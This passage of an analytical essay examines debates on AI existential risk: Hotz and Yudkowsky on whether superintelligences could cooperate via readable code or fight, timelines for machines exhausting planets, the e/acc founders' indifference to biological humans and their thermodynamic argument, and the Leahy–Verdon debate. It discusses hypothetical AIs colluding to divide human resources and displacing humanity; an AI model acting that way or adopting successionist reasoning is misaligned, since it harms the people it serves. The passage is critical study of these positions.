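The argument that Hotz enjoyed most concerned a puzzle from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With invented payoffs, it looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

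A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get by cooperating. In a one-shot game, neither can later punish the other for defecting.

The puzzle mattered because Hotz had asked why the fight would be between humans and machines, when humans fight wars against one another. Yudkowsky thought that sufficiently smart systems would fight only to exterminate, because otherwise both sides could foresee how a war would end and agree to something better. For example, if two AIs fought over 100 units of resources, the war might destroy 30 of them and the stronger AI might have a 60% chance of taking the other 70. It would get 42 on average and its rival 28, so a peaceful split of 57 and 43 would be better for both. The two AIs could also agree to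 divide up whatever humans own, and humans would be too weak to be worth including in the deal.

But each AI might gain by signing the deal and then breaking it, so the deal is a prisoner's dilemma. Hotz said cooperation was impossible when the game is played only once, and he called this the crux of the debate. Yudkowsky thought superintelligences would have strong reasons to find a way to cooperate and would be clever enough to succeed.

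Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate if they can read each other's code. One such program cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". Each program cooperates once it finds a proof, so a proof would make the statement true. By the theorem, the proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate. The program defects against an opponent that always defects, because there is no proof that such an opponent will cooperate.

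Hotz knew this work and thought it was irrelevant. He wrote that real AI systems are "inscrutable weight matrices", huge tables of numbers about which nobody can prove such things, and he thought they would stay that way. He also wouldn't hand over his source code to someone he was negotiating with. He was 99% sure that two complex systems in the real world with limited time could not cooperate.

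That seems too confident. An AI could keep its own weights secret and send a short negotiating program that the other side could check line by line, but the AI behind the program might not honour the result. The two might instead build a third system together, each checking the other's work, and put it in charge of the disputed resources. Either scheme needs a way to verify that a machine is running the code its owner displays, and nobody has shown that this can work between rivals with strong reasons to cheat. Hotz could also have been challenged on his assumption that the interaction would be "one-shot". Two AIs in the same solar system would deal with each other constantly, and repeated dealings make cooperation much easier. His assumption fits best when one side could win outright, because the loser could not retaliate.

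Hotz also argued that if one AI can verify that another will keep its word, somebody has solved the alignment problem, and that if alignment cannot be solved, AIs can't unite against anyone. When Yudkowsky said that a universe where alignment is impossible would be a very strange one, Hotz replied that it was probably ours. But AIs might solve the problem long after people had lost the power to use the solution. And if alignment is impossible, not even the people who built these systems can control them.

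Even if Hotz is right that superintelligences would betray one another forever, that would not make them friendly to humans. Leahy had already told him this, and *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written by a viewer of the debate, makes the same point. People might survive by playing the superintelligences off against each other, but that usually requires something to bargain with. At about 1:27, Patel also asked why such conflict would save us.

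### The other planets first

Earlier, about 46 minutes in, Hotz had said that if he were a superintelligence, his first thought would not be to take out the humans. Yudkowsky said it would be the first move, because humans can build rival superintelligences. Hotz then said his real worry was that AIs would give people everything they ever wanted, which left Yudkowsky briefly speechless. Hotz added that the AIs might come back for humans once they had built a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light) and used up the other planets. Until then he saw no reason to worry, because he was not the easy target.

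This is mostly a forecast about the order in which machines would take things. It answers the fear that AIs will want people's atoms, but not Yudkowsky's point that humans are dangerous to AIs because they can build competitors. Being last in that order wouldn't protect people either, because a complete Dyson sphere built inside the Earth's orbit would cut off the sunlight and they would freeze, even if no machine came for their atoms.

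At 1:18:45 Patel returned to this and asked why a superintelligence wouldn't kill Hotz later, after building its Dyson spheres. One viewer who disliked the answer paraphrased Hotz as saying that this wasn't his problem, because it would happen slowly and so be a matter for future generations. The paraphrase fits the way Hotz ended the debate, when he predicted that AIs would fight one another forever over resources while humans went on fighting humans, and was content with that prospect.

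Patel moved the debate from whether the machines would come to how bad it would be if they did. Hotz answered that this would be a long way off, not that it would be good. That is a reason for leaving the problem to somebody else, and its strength depends on how far off the machines are. Yudkowsky objected at once that exponential growth doesn't work like that.

### How long is "later"?

Hotz estimated that AIs would run out of other planets and come for people in about a thousand years. This can be checked by counting how many times the material in human use would have to double. Humans now have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg in use, in everything from roads to phones. The Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroid belt together weigh 1.44 × 10²⁴ kg, about 1.3 billion times as much, so reaching that total would take just over thirty doublings. Hotz had also mentioned Jupiter as an easier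 source of atoms than people. Jupiter weighs about 1.9 × 10²⁷ kg, and using it up as well would take about ten more doublings.

| Time to double | Without Jupiter | With Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (the world economy at 3% growth) | about 700 years | about 935 years |
| 5 years | about 150 years | about 200 years |
| 4 years (Hotz's figure for computing power) | about 120 years | about 160 years |
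| 2 years (the rate Hotz welcomed on his blog) | about 60 years | about 80 years |

One viewer's published summary of the debate mistakenly gives 649 years for five-year doublings without Jupiter. Thirty doublings of five years each take about 150 years, and a total of 649 years would require each doubling to take more than 21 years.

Hotz's thousand years is about right if machines use up Jupiter too and grow no faster than the human economy does today. But on his blog the next day, he wrote that work would pass to machines that double ten times faster than the economy, so the economy might double every two years. "That doesn't sound like doom, that sounds awesome!" he wrote. At that rate, the other planets would last sixty to eighty years. Hotz was 33 and might well be dead by then, but a child born when the growth began could live to see the planets used up.

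The later doublings would probably be slower, because taking a planet apart produces enormous waste heat and lifting the pieces off it takes enormous energy. The early ones would still be a problem for people, because nearly everything that would be growing is on Earth. After ten doublings, humans and machines together would have about a thousand times as much material in use as now, or about two tonnes per square metre if it were spread evenly over the planet, oceans included. With two-year doublings, that is twenty years away. "The other planets first" is therefore reassuring only if the machines move their industry into space very early, even though the Earth is close at hand and weighs four times as much as the Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroids together.

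Leaving distant problems to the people who will face them makes sense when today's decisions don't affect those problems. Someone alive in 1023 could have done nothing useful about the problems of 2023, and would probably have guessed wrongly what they were. But Hotz and Yudkowsky were arguing about machines that people now alive are building. The case for leaving a problem to later generations is also much weaker when the problem is sixty years away rather than a thousand.

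### Patel's last question and Yudkowsky's closing picture

When Patel asked at 1:27 why endless conflict among AIs would save anyone, Hotz replied that nature still exists although humans dominate the planet, and that AIs might like people and keep them around. The comparison with nature is not very comforting, because humans have wiped out many species without particularly meaning to, and most large wild animals now live where people allow them to. Humans in that position would be displaced even if nobody died. Hotz's reply is also odd because he had told Leahy that a tiger is diminished by life in a zoo.

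Yudkowsky ended with an analogy to perpetual motion. Inventors make their machines so complicated that they can no longer see the flaw, he said, but the reason no collection of gears can run for ever is simpler than any of the machines. Similarly, if none of the superintelligences wants humans to be alive and free, no clever arrangement of them will produce that result. He said the humans would end up gone and the galaxy dull. There might be Dyson spheres, "but there's not people to wonder at them and care about each other".

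The analogy is weaker than it sounds. Perpetual motion violates a law of physics, but no law prevents a system from producing good results that none of its parts intends. A baker who doesn't care about the customers still feeds them, though the baker does need their money. Yudkowsky's argument works only if humans have nothing that superintelligences need, which was his point about planets and suns.

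In his last picture, Yudkowsky lamented more than the loss of the human species. He thought the minds that replaced it would not wonder at anything or care about one another. Someone who would happily accept good successors could share this objection. Hotz didn't respond by praising the AIs or what they might build. He closed by returning to the prisoner's dilemma and to foom, claiming again that they had agreed there would be no foom. Yudkowsky again said that they hadn't, and that his argument didn't depend on it.

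### What Hotz was afraid of

Yudkowsky might have been less surprised that Hotz feared getting everything he wanted if he had listened to the Fridman interview. Fridman asked whether Hotz agreed that AI would almost surely kill everyone. "Yes, but maybe for a different reason," Hotz said. He thought nuclear weapons had not killed everyone because they are so hard to use for any practical purpose. You usually fight a war to rule people, and a nuclear strike leaves you with radioactive rubble. AI offers many small, useful buttons, so people will press them, which he called "just the nature of humanity."

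Hotz thought the most obvious ending was that people would amuse themselves to death, "staring at that infinite TikTok and forgetting to eat", or perhaps just stop having children. He compared this with David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*, in which a film is so entertaining that people who see it want nothing else and will cut off a finger to see it again. He expected someone to build a real version with AI that generates video. One fixed film couldn't hold a human brain for ever, he thought, but a stream that adapts to each viewer, with a hundred humanities' worth of intelligence behind it, could. He believed the danger came from other people who would use such machines to manipulate you, and he called the idea that a machine would rebel against its creator by itself "sci-fi B movie garbage".

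A few minutes later he took back much of his yes. He said AI would kill "everything we call society today" but probably not the human species, which is very hard to kill. Some people would survive and rebuild, with strong religious taboos against technology, a little like the Amish. He thought the AIs would probably die out after such an apocalypse, because robots need chips and the factories that make them, while all life can reproduce without a factory. Yudkowsky answered a version of this argument in the debate by saying that bacteria already copy themselves and that an advanced AI would not keep using silicon.

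Hotz's pessimism wasn't new. His 2016 USENIX speaker biography, *George Hotz*, includes the line that he "thinks we have about 19 years left on this planet", which would be 2035. It may be a joke, since he also called AI the last problem humanity would ever have to solve. Still, it is hard to call him an optimist when he had been predicting the end for seven years, even half in jest.

### Did he accept a future without people?

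Some listeners thought Hotz had said he would be content with a world without people. One critic who took detailed notes wrote that Hotz's world of warring superintelligences clearly leads to a future with no humans and nothing that humans value, and could not see why Hotz found this acceptable. Hotz accepted the war, but it is less certain that he agreed it would end that way. If he believed that superintelligences would cancel one another out or keep people around, he was making a bad forecast but had not said he would be content with a world without people.

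The Fridman interview gives some support to the successionist reading. Hotz called computers "another stack for life" and said that he would not discriminate between them and biological life. He wanted AI friends cleverer than he was, and hoped that his creations would one day stand "eye to eye with me". But someone can welcome machines as equals without wanting them to take over. In the same interview he praised effective accelerationism, the movement for the fastest possible technological growth, because growth makes food cheap and lifts people out of poverty. In the debate he hoped that our civilisation would spread across the galaxy. He gave no sign of thinking that the warring AIs would make anything worthwhile, as a successionist would need to think. He also imagined the AIs dying out for lack of chip factories, which a successionist is unlikely to do.

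Hotz's blog post suggests that his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about facts. He wrote that he was "so glad we reached an empirical point of disagreement", meaning the prisoner's dilemma, and the rest of the post is also about what machines will be able to do. Miessler also took the disagreement to be factual. He understood Hotz to be saying that people would have time to adjust and that AIs had no reason to develop hostile goals of their own, and his account mentions no disagreement about values. On this reading, Hotz would have been as worried as Yudkowsky if he had come to believe that superintelligences could strike bargains with one another.

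But a purely factual denial doesn't explain Hotz's answer at 1:18:45. Patel had granted him everything he wanted, including slow growth and the other planets going first, and then asked about the people at the end. Someone who thought that outcome terrible might have said so and added that it wouldn't happen, but Hotz said that it wasn't his problem. He was indifferent to what happened to strangers in a thousand years, as a great many people are. He did care about people's lives in general, since he was angry about tyranny and frightened of infinite TikTok.

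Hotz probably denied that AI would replace humans soon and was indifferent to whether it did so in the far future. The denial explains why he and Yudkowsky spent an hour on foom and diamond robots, and it can be tested against evidence. The indifference depends on replacement being a thousand years away, which his own assumption of a doubling every two years shortens to less than a century. Nobody asked him whether he would mind if it happened in sixty years, to people he might now know as children.

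## 2022 to late 2023: what effective accelerationists said about human survival

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a pun on the name of Amazon's founder, announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. The name, usually shortened to e/acc, mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who fear AI. On 10 July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous user, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that became the movement's founding text. It was much stranger than Hotz's later praise of the movement to Fridman, which was about cheap food and people escaping poverty.

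### What the founders wrote about biological life

Jezos and bayeslord wrote that their movement had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon. Jezos described himself as a post-humanist and held that consciousness would have to move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars. The two founders recommended working directly on technologies that would speed up this move. They expected people to come to see attachment to the human form much as we now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

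The effective accelerationists who wrote the list made clear in 2022 that they did not mind whether the future was biological, but they never wrote that humans would die out or that anyone should kill them. Their word for the move away from biology was "transduced", which could mean copying willing people's minds into computers, or building new minds and letting human ones dwindle. The difference would matter a great deal to someone like Leahy, who doesn't want his mother to die.

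They also argued that if every species in our ancestry had feared its own evolutionary offshoots, humans would never have existed. That is true, and most people are glad to exist. But an offshoot can do well while harming its relatives. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, and humans have endangered chimpanzees by hunting them and clearing their forests. Calling that outcome good assumes that the offshoot's gains matter more than its relatives' losses.

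The founders accepted successors to humanity on the condition that consciousness survived. According to *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a Truthdig article by the philosopher Émile Torres, Jezos and a colleague called the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome". They wanted to reduce risks "to life itself, as a whole", and also promised more human flourishing and a larger human population. Their acceptance of successors came close to endorsement, because they thought people should speed up their arrival.

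Torres points out that many of the movement's opponents would accept a similar lack of allegiance to biology, so this doesn't by itself separate e/acc from the people it mocks. Bostrom counts it as a catastrophe if machines without consciousness replace biological life, which suggests that conscious ones might be acceptable. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worries about human extinction, has written that keeping humanity as it is now forever might waste most of its potential. The two sides disagree much more about whether good successors will emerge without anyone taking special care.

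### The thermodynamic argument

Jezos and bayeslord based their case for growth on physics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, and entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, which rises as free energy turns into waste heat. Their argument has five steps:

1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and turn it into more entropy.
2. Living things do this, and copies of them do more of it, so evolution is a special case of the first step.
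3. Intelligence helps living things to find patterns that lead to more resources, so the universe favours it too.
4. Companies, states and markets are larger intelligences made of many people, and capitalism moves resources to whichever of them are useful.
5. People should therefore speed the process up, by developing technology quickly, regulating it little and expanding into space.

The founders called this following the "will of the universe". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which Jezos made it sound more like a religion: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us."

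The first step comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who built on a formula that G. E. Crooks published in 1999. It compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process adds to its surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, a tiny number. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, illustrates the formula with a billiard table. A rolling ball stops because friction turns its motion into heat, and it could start again by itself only if the atoms of the cloth all happened to kick it at once. For a 170-gram ball that had been rolling at one metre per second, the odds against this are about e^(2 × 10¹⁹) to one.

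England used the formula to compare two states that a system might reach when an outside source keeps feeding it energy, as the Sun does the Earth. Which state is likelier depends on four things: how much energy the system turns into heat on the way there, how close each state is to equilibrium, how easily the change could undo itself, and how much the waste heat varies from one route to another. Turning more energy into heat makes a state likelier if the other three are equal. Jezos and bayeslord, the founders, focused on the amount of heat and left the other three factors out of the first step of their argument.

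The LessWrong essay accepts England's derivation but imagines sealing off a tree and its soil so that only light and heat can pass through. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on leaves or bare earth, so the tree gets no advantage from dissipation, and it eventually dies and rots. Mercury is a planet-sized example. It gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth and has 0.38 times the Earth's radius, so in total it receives between two-thirds and one and a half times as much sunlight, yet it has no life. England's result also assumes an outside source of energy. The universe as a whole has no known outside source, so the result can't be used to infer a purpose for the universe.

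The argument does not depend on England's work, though, because ordinary natural selection already implies that whatever copies itself fastest becomes common. Jezos and bayeslord also cited Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members' fitness varies more, and took it as a reason to prefer free markets to central control.

Suppose half of an economy grows at 6% a year and the other half doesn't grow. Average growth is 3% in the first year, but it rises every year as the growing half becomes a larger share of the total. After fifty years that half makes up about 95% of the economy, and average growth is nearly 6%, whereas an economy in which everything grew at 3% would still be growing at 3%. This is a fair argument for letting people try different things.

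If people run the half of the economy that stands still and machines run the half that grows, people would control a twentieth of it after fifty years, even though nobody had attacked them. Jezos and bayeslord expected higher forms of intelligence to be "naturally statistically favored", so their argument implies that people will be displaced, at least in the sense of losing control, unless something keeps humans growing as fast as the machines.

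### From "is" to "ought"

The first four steps describe how the world works, but the fifth recommends something. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers often move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Facts about energy don't show that people should use more of it without a further premise that using energy is good. Torres calls this inference a fallacy that any philosophy undergraduate would spot. A reader of the founding text made the same objection in a comment about a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body feed younger living things.

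The LessWrong essay adds that infants also often died of natural causes, and that people were right to resist this. And if the tendency were as strong as a law of physics, nobody would need to campaign for it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, summarises the e/acc view as being that "we may not have much choice" about a hand-off to machines. But accelerationists must think that people can at least choose the speed, and they then need a reason to prefer going faster.

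A defender of Jezos replied in a comment on *Unpicking Extinction*, another LessWrong essay. The commenter wrote that entropy has about the same role in e/acc as money has in Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest. It is a strong sign that you are on the right track, but it isn't good in itself. On this reading, the founders already valued a large, intelligent and conscious civilisation and used energy consumption to measure progress towards it, so they never derived an "ought" from physics.

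This reply deals with Hume's problem by stating its value judgment openly at the start. But economic growth has accompanied better human lives for two centuries partly because growth needed people as workers and customers. Machines that could do all the work and buying would break that connection, so energy use would no longer be a good sign of better lives in the case where e/acc relies on it most.

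Jezos and bayeslord wrote that there was no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning clever machines with no inner experience, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They thought that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale. Evolution produced conscious animals, presumably because consciousness was useful to them, which lends their view some support. But this shows only that consciousness was useful in brains, which evolution had to build step by step out of cells, and engineers may have another route to the same abilities. Human history also shows that conscious minds are not always kind.

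They were confident that their condition would be met, so it did little to restrain them. Yudkowsky suspected that it made no difference at all. In late 2023, according to *Unpicking Extinction*, he described his model of Jezos as someone who would be happy "so long as entropy increases faster than it otherwise would". He said he would take it seriously if Jezos replied that AIs of almost any design would care about other conscious minds and would raise any humans who asked to equality with themselves. Jezos would also have to say that he would back off if he became convinced that this was false.

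The last part is the useful one because it addresses whether effective accelerationists' position depends on their optimistic forecast. The founding text predicts that machines will be conscious, but it includes no commitment to change course if they aren't. It doesn't mention whether the machines would care about anyone.

### What the founders said aloud

The founders talked about the movement differently in public conversation. In early 2023 they held a Twitter Space, a live audio event, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit. According to the rough transcript in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos mentioned having "some sort of cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent", and nobody asked what it meant for humans. Andreessen said that society had stagnated since the 1970s, that people were missing out on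 gains in human welfare, and that technology and growth needed to go as fast as possible. He asked whether that was e/acc, and Jezos said he had "nailed it".

That definition contains nothing about leaving biology behind, so anyone who had learned of e/acc through it, as many supporters probably had, could sincerely deny that the movement had anything to do with replacing people. Bayeslord said the founders had published only their principles because they were busy and didn't want to spend their time on 50,000-word rebuttals. Bayeslord added that being hard to read had "helped minimize the attack surface area", though unintentionally. This left critics with only a few ambiguous lines to work from.

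The speakers came closest to discussing the displacement of humans when Masad and Andreessen turned to Nick Land, the philosopher whose earlier accelerationism e/acc borrowed from. Masad explained Land's idea that capitalism is an alien intelligence with its own direction, which might not benefit humanity, and that perhaps "it's not our place to tell it where it goes". Andreessen said that this would make people its slaves. They then moved on to e/acc's different view, that capitalism "keeps giving" and is good. Jezos did not discuss what should happen if it stopped giving to humans.

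The longest debate before Leahy's took place in September 2023, when Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who thinks AI is very likely to destroy humanity, argued with Jezos, bayeslord and other e/acc supporters for nearly four hours on an X (formerly Twitter) Space. Shapira republished it on his podcast, Doom Debates, on 30 December 2025 as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*. The details here come from that episode (Shapira 2025).

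The speakers mostly argued about what AI could do, including runaway self-improvement, when a tool becomes an agent, whether a ten-megabyte program could act as an AI virus, and how hard it would be to switch off a dangerous system. Bayeslord joined after about an hour, and Jezos a few minutes later. Jezos began with the difference between knowing physics and having read the internet. One chapter is about a 5% probability of doom by GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and humanity survived, as anyone who gave that estimate would also have expected.

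Shapira, an opponent of the effective accelerationists, says they thought superintelligence was unlikely to disempower humanity because that would be an exception to the rule that speeding up technology is always beneficial. His paraphrase is not generous. If it is accurate, their reasoning was backwards, since the rule can only hold for AI if the risk is already known to be small.

In his description of the September Space, Shapira does not report anyone saying that displacement would be acceptable. If anyone did say so, it was most likely in a nineteen-minute chapter that he titled "Galactic Resources vs. Human Extermination". That title could refer to an argument about whether AIs would bother to kill people when a whole galaxy of material was available, which is Hotz's point about the other planets, or to an argument about whether settling the galaxy would be worth the extermination.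 Shapira campaigns against building superintelligence and had good reason to publicize such an admission, so its absence from his account is some evidence that nobody made one plainly. The September Space is therefore weak support for calling e/acc successionist, and the 2022 text is much better evidence.

Some outsiders had already concluded that effective accelerationists wanted humans replaced. In November 2023, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* described the movement's aim, for anyone who takes AGI seriously, as "to accelerate the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". This goes further than the founding text, which never mentions extinction. It treats what would probably follow from the founders' plan as their goal, though they would have said that machines and people could flourish together.

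The following month Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google (Fortune, 2023) and co-founded Extropic, which designs AI chips. Verdon confirmed this, and in February 2024 he answered Leahy's questions under his own name.

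## February 2024: Connor Leahy against Guillaume Verdon

Tim Scarfe published Leahy's debate with Verdon on 3 February 2024, two months after Forbes revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos. In the meantime, Verdon had given a long interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Fridman opened it by saying that a "doxxing article" had merged Verdon's two identities. Some people hoped the debate would show what Verdon really thought about humans. One of them, commenting on a critical essay about Verdon, thought one of his tweets implied some transhumanist position but "not necessarily extinction", and expected Leahy to clear this up.

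Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) lasts three hours, and Scarfe's chapter list shows where the time went. The first 34 minutes of argument went on hypothetical questions. Three chapters about value take up 38 minutes between them, and one about institutions and regulation takes 36. The chapter called "AI discussion" lasts five minutes. (Times here are for the podcast. The video runs about five minutes later throughout.)

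Two viewers published long notes on the debate and judged it differently. One, who posted *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* on LessWrong, is halfway between the two camps and thinks AI could become an existential threat but is nowhere near being one yet. This viewer found Leahy's conduct embarrassing. The other, a critic of effective accelerationism who shares many of Leahy's fears, thought the discussion was fair and useful, and said both participants had thought so too. Most of the exchanges below are the first viewer's paraphrases, so the wording is approximate.

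### Questions that begin with "if"

Leahy opened by asking whether any technology should ever be banned. That part of the debate lasted more than fifteen minutes, and by the end Verdon had conceded that it was possible.

Leahy later explained on Twitter why he asks such questions. If he asks, "If AGI were dangerous, would you agree that nobody should open-source it?", people tend to hear a claim that AGI is dangerous, and answer that it isn't. But Leahy wants to know what they would think if it were. More than one opponent had told him they would publish a dangerous AGI anyway. He sees no point in spending an hour on evidence of danger with such an opponent, because it can't change their position. If the opponent agrees that a dangerous AGI should stay closed, the danger is a crux and worth arguing about. He added that asking these questions can still use up the time when someone needs twenty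 minutes to answer yes or no.

The method suits the question of displacement well, but Verdon had some reason to be slow. Once he agreed that some technologies should be banned, "accelerate" became a policy with exceptions, and he could see that Leahy would propose AI as the next one.

The next example was leaded petrol. From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking. It was cheap and drivers liked it, but the exhaust damaged children's brains in every country that used it. Drivers didn't pay for that damage, so buyers and sellers had no market incentive to stop, and governments eventually had to ban the additive. A defender of growth can accept this example, since people discovered the harm and fixed it while economies kept growing. But it doesn't show what to do about a mistake that nobody survives.

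Leahy asked Verdon whether someone who discovered how to trigger false vacuum decay should hide the method or publish it. The vacuum of space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, in which case physicists call it a false vacuum. If a small region dropped to the lower state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy every atom it reached. Nobody knows how to cause this, and if it can happen at all, it probably won't for far longer than the universe has existed.

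Commenters under the LessWrong post recognised a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, in which humanity draws inventions blindly from an urn and can't put any back. Most have been good and some mixed, but one might destroy any civilisation that draws it. One commenter thought this was the real topic of the debate and that AI was just one case of it. The viewer who wrote the notes disagreed. The two camps dispute whether AI is such an invention, and Leahy couldn't settle that by getting Verdon to agree that such an invention would be bad.

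I think both are right about different parts of the debate. Leahy needed Verdon to agree that openness and speed have limits, and the vacuum example was a clear way to ask whether they do.

 Getting a yes to it still left him with all the work of showing that AI belongs in the same class.

Verdon answered with his own hypothetical: if dangerous aliens exist, a civilisation that holds back to be safe may be conquered by a stronger one. The logic is sound, since standing still also carries a risk, but the risk from aliens is very small. Suppose the chance of hostile aliens turning up is one in a million every year, which is far too high given that none has come in four billion years. A fifty-year delay would then add a risk of 0.005%. If the same delay cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a single percentage point, it would remove two hundred times as much risk as it added. Verdon made a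 stronger argument half an hour later, when he raised war and global competition, because rival countries exist and are only a few years apart.

### Growth and puppies

At 39:26, Leahy and Verdon began discussing what growth is for. Leahy argued that a person who really aims at growth can't care about anything else. Verdon asked how Leahy's own values could be anything other than growth, and Leahy said that he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. He had given Bach and Hotz a more serious version of this answer, about his mother and his friends.

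The viewer on LessWrong thought Leahy's argument was an unfair trick that works against any value. By the same reasoning, someone who likes puppies could be accused of wanting everyone to starve, because people busy cuddling puppies wouldn't grow food. A commenter replied that Leahy wants many things, each of which limits the others, whereas Verdon seemed to be defining the good as growth. The commenter cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Growth has long gone along with better lives, the commenter argued, but someone who pursues growth alone will eventually have to choose between the two, and will choose growth.

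The commenter's reply is correct if growth is Verdon's only terminal value. According to the critic's notes, however, Verdon admitted briefly but clearly, at least once during the debate, that growth and free energy are not the only things he values for their own sake. The speakers didn't discuss the admission further, and it settles less than it seems to.

In one possible future, machines run everything without people and the economy grows at 10% a year. In another, people stay in charge and it grows at 8%. The economy without people is about six times larger after a century, 39 times larger after two, and nearly ten thousand times larger after five. Someone who values only growth prefers the first future. Someone who also values human beings, but counts them as worth some fixed amount of growth, prefers the second over short periods and the first over long ones, because compound growth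 eventually outweighs any fixed amount. Only someone who treats human survival as a requirement, or who thinks extra growth matters less and less, will always prefer the second.

Verdon's admission places him in one of the last two groups. Leahy could have found out which by asking how much growth Verdon would give up to keep people in control.

### Why do you like friendship?

The chapter on "is" and "ought" begins at 52:38 and grew out of the discussion of puppies. In the viewer's paraphrase, Verdon asked Leahy why he liked friendship, then answered that evolution had hard-coded it into humans. Leahy told him he was confusing "is" and "ought". The viewer disagreed, and thought Leahy kept using the phrase to make Verdon look foolish. One commenter thought Verdon was clearly confusing the two. Another agreed with Leahy but wished he had stopped to explain the mistake to the audience.

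"Why do you like friendship?" can be a request for a cause or for a justification. Evolution is a good answer if the request is for a cause, since our ancestors did better with allies and so left descendants who enjoy having friends. But it doesn't follow that friendship is good only for survival, or that a person who likes friends unknowingly wants growth. People evolved to enjoy sex because it leads to children, but a couple using contraception haven't misunderstood what they want. If Verdon meant that wanting friendship is really wanting growth, Leahy's complaint was fair.

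A better, related argument is that values survive only if the creatures that hold them do. A society of people who love friendship and neglect everything else may lose out to a tougher one, leaving less friendship in the world. If so, growth helps protect what Leahy cares about, and he should want a good deal of it. He could accept that without giving up any of his values. The disagreement would then be factual, about how much growth it takes to keep friendship safe and whether building superintelligent machines would protect friendship or end it.

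The same argument can also be used against Verdon. Selection for growth favored friendship in humans because they needed one another. If machines cooperate without liking anybody, friendship will no longer help growth, and anyone who wants it to last will have to protect it deliberately.

### Free energy and the end of everything

The third long passage about value begins at 1:28:49. Leahy said that effective accelerationism was evidently not about maximising entropy. Verdon agreed and said it was about maximising free energy. Leahy asked whether the movement should then want to collapse the false vacuum.

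The viewer called this question "Holy mother of bad faith". Normally it would be in bad faith, because people who say they value something don't mean that nothing else counts. But one commenter defended it, despite thinking that Leahy had debated very poorly overall. Verdon had always said that his ideas came from physics, in particular from the Crooks formula. A formula doesn't include reasonable exceptions, so it is fair to ask someone who takes their values from one about extreme cases.

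What the right answer is depends on what Verdon meant by maximising free energy, and there are at least three possibilities.

- **Keep as much of it as possible.** In a closed system the energy available for work can only fall, so the way to keep the most is to do the least. This would recommend putting out the stars, and is the reverse of what Verdon wants.
- **Use it up as fast as possible.** A commenter thought he must have meant this, since it fits his earlier writing. Leahy's question is then a real problem, because it is hard to think of anything that would release more energy at once than the decay of the vacuum.
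- **Have a civilisation capture and use as much as possible.** Another commenter asked how anyone would harness the energy from vacuum decay. Nobody could, so on this reading the collapse would be worthless and Verdon could reject it without embarrassment.

He would surely choose the last. His movement's talk of spreading to the stars suggests this, and its 2022 founding text called the loss of consciousness in the universe the worst thing that could happen. But if what matters is having a civilisation that uses energy, machines that capture sunlight count for as much as people who do, unless Verdon adds some reason beyond physics to prefer people.

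Vacuum decay was therefore a poor test of whether Verdon minded machines replacing humans. It would kill both and leave nothing that could ever think again, so someone who wants humanity to last forever would refuse it, and so would someone who can't wait for machines to take over. One of Leahy's defenders explained that he might have overlooked this because he sees a runaway superintelligence as not so different from vacuum decay, in that both kill everybody and leave a future with no value. But that is true only for someone who has already decided that a future of machines would be worthless, which is what Leahy needed to ask Verdon about. He might have learned more by describing conscious, inventive machines that spread through the galaxy after the last human had died, and asking whether that was a good outcome.

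### What Verdon's statements amount to

Sorted by the five kinds of statement, what Verdon said comes out like this:

| What Verdon said | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Some technologies might have to be banned | A concession about policy, with no bearing on whether displacement would be bad |
| Growth, or free energy, is the thing to maximise | Endorsement only if he values nothing else and expects machines to grow faster without people |
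| Growth and free energy are not his only terminal values | Blocks that inference, without saying what else he values or how much |
| Evolution made humans like friendship | A factual claim; close to suspended judgement if he meant that human attachments carry no authority |
| People should be free to build things or to go and live in the woods | Assumes that there will still be people; silent about who runs the world around the woods |
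| Policy on catastrophic AI is needed at some point, but it is far too early now | Factual denial, limited to the present |

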